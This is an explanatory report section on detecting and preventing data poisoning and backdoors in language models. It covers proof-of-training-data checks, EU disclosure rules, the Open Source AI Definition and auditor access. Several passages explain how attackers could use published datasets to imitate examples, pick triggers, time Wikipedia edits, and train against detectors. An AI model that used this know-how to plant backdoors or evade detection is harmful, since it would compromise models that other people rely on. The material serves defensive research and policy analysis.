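Choi and colleagues call a solution to this problem a proof of training data. They propose checks on a record of the training run, which includes the data, the code, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way, known as checkpoints. These checks take less computing power than the obvious solution, which is to repeat the whole run. The researchers point out that a government that repeated every model's run would need as much computing power as all the developers together.

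Before training, the developer computes a number called a seed. If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the hashes of the $n$ training examples, the seed is

$$s = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, h_n \,\|\, r)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins values end to end, and $r$ is a small random number the developer chooses. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing a single character in the dataset would reshuffle that order, so after training, a developer can't invent a different dataset that fits the checkpoints.

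The person checking, called the verifier, then tests whether each checkpoint had just learned from the examples that the record lists for that stage. This relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, the measure is

$$\mathcal{M}(d,W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d,W)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the example and $\bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}$ is the average loss on text that the developer kept out of training. Suppose the average held-out loss stays at 3.0 while the loss on a recipe is 3.0 at one checkpoint, 2.7 at the next and 2.9 at the one after. The measure goes from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, which suggests that the model trained on the recipe between the first two checkpoints. One recipe could do this by chance, so the verifier averages over many examples.

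If part of the record looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat that part of the training and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The other checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run when the verifier tests 1% of the examples.

Choi and colleagues tested the checks mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using a checkpoint for each of 18 segments of its training. The checks exposed records that joined two training runs and records with invented checkpoints. They also usually detected when the developer had skipped some of the listed data.

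Secretly added data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test the model on examples they have never seen. In one experiment, the researchers added 5% unlisted computer code to one training segment. The memorisation test did not detect the code, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount during that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed the mismatch. A smaller addition might not stand out. The verifier would then have to pick segments at random, and repeating 2 of the 18 would give only an 11% chance of including the altered one.

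Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, proof of training data, can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It could show that a developer used essentially the dataset they published, but the developer could still have added the 250 documents that were enough to insert a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. A developer has to set the seed before training starts, so it is harder to prove anything about an existing model. However, EleutherAI's Pythia models come with their checkpoints and exact data order, and Choi and colleagues found the same memorisation pattern in them.

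### What attackers gain from open data

Publishing a dataset also helps attackers. They can study what normal examples look like and imitate them, look for rare subjects that would make good triggers, and test their poison against copies of public filters. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, they know which sites developers will download from. The attackers that Carlini and colleagues describe need little skill and no information beyond the published list.

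Attackers don't need to break into anything to poison a dataset that accepts contributions. Ignoring practical obstacles such as bans and limits on editing, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a Wikipedia snapshot. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were higher than for English. A popular instruction dataset with open contributions carries a similar risk, because one malicious submission, if accepted, can reach every model trained on the dataset.

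Keeping the final dataset secret doesn't prevent most poisoning, because a closed developer may still draw on the public web, Wikipedia and other people's datasets, and an attacker can poison those sources without knowing how the developer combines them. If a developer publishes the dataset after training, attackers can no longer change what that model learned from, but they can use the dataset to plan an attack on the next model.

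Knowing the defences may help an attacker more than knowing the data. Khilar's detector failed against an attacker who could train directly against its score. By contrast, Graf and colleagues knew the filters used for Dolma 3, a public dataset, but revising their poison to suit those filters brought no significant improvement. A developer worried about this could publish the data but keep some of the screening methods private.

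### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, even if the model is open source. European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

- **Public datasets.** The developer names and links to every "large" one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images. A general description is enough for the rest.
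- **Scraped websites.** The developer lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **Private data.** For licensed data, the developer states only that it exists and what type it is. Other private datasets need names only if their use is already public knowledge.
- **AI-written data.** The developer names any general-purpose models on the market that produced it.
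- **Size.** For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

The template doesn't require individual examples or the exact mix of sources, so nobody could run a data-side detector on the summary. An outsider could follow the links and screen the large public datasets, but wouldn't know exactly which parts the developer used.

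The 3% threshold also leaves out many of the datasets that a defender would most want to see. If a developer uses 10 trillion tokens of public text, it does not have to name a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens. Tulu 3, the public instruction dataset with 939,343 examples, would contain less than 1 billion tokens even at 1,000 tokens per example, or under 0.01% of the total. Small websites could also fall outside the top 10% of domains, and 250 poisoned documents would fit on a very small website. If the rules treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider, the company has to report only the data it added, so an instruction dataset could easily exceed the threshold.

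If researchers find poison in a well-known public dataset, they could still use the summaries to look up which models list it. The names of the models that wrote synthetic data would also help an auditor who has that data, since Jürß and Liò identified the target of Phantom Transfer much more reliably when they knew which model had written the poison.

Few developers complied at first. The duty applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models released before the duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

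### What counts as open source

The Open Source AI Definition is a voluntary standard from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the main definition of open-source software. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) dates it to October 2024. The standard requires much more disclosure than the EU summary. Developers must release the weights and the complete code for filtering the data and training the model, describe all the training data, and list where to get any of it that is public or for sale.

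Developers can meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI without releasing all their training data. The organisation's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, explains that they must share data they can legally redistribute, but need only describe data they can't share, such as medical records. The organisation argues that requiring all the data would restrict open-source AI to a tiny niche. Pythia and OLMo were among the models that met the definition in its trial phase, while Llama 2 and Grok did not.

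An outsider could run a data-side detector on whatever training data they could obtain. For a model trained entirely on redistributable data, that would be the full training set. For other models, web links may have stopped working or may now lead to different content, and the definition doesn't require hashes that would reveal the change. The detector also couldn't find poison in the private part of the data.

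The definition aims to let a skilled person build a "substantially equivalent system", which is different from letting them inspect the original. If the cooking company can't share its customers' questions, an outsider could write 10,000 similar ones from the company's description. An assistant trained on these would probably be free of the backdoor, because the outsider would have no reason to write about turnips whenever a question mentions a copper kettle. But screening the new pairs wouldn't detect the poison in the old ones.

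### Access for auditors only

Choi and colleagues designed their checks for a trusted auditor who sees the data and weights in confidence. Such an auditor could run any detector that works on training data on the complete dataset, including the parts that privacy or copyright law bars from publication, and attackers would learn very little. But everyone else has to rely on the auditor's skill and honesty. An auditor may also check the data only once, whereas anyone can screen a public dataset again when a better method appears.

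| Form of disclosure | Who can run a data-side detector | Who can retrain on the same data | What attackers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication with hashes | Anyone | Anyone with enough computing power | The exact contents |
| Access for auditors | The auditors | The auditors, if they have enough computing power | Very little |
| Open Source AI Definition | Anyone, on the parts they can obtain | Anyone with enough computing power, but often only approximately | The sources and the filtering code |
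| EU summary | Anyone, on the public datasets it names | Nobody | The main sources |

A developer could also combine these forms. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer might give the verifier only hashes at first and supply the full data later, on a secure computer. If the developer published a hash of every training document, an outsider who later found a poisoned web page could compute its hash and look for it in the list. This would work only if the outsider had exactly the same text as the developer, after the same cleaning, so the developer would also need to publish the cleaning code.
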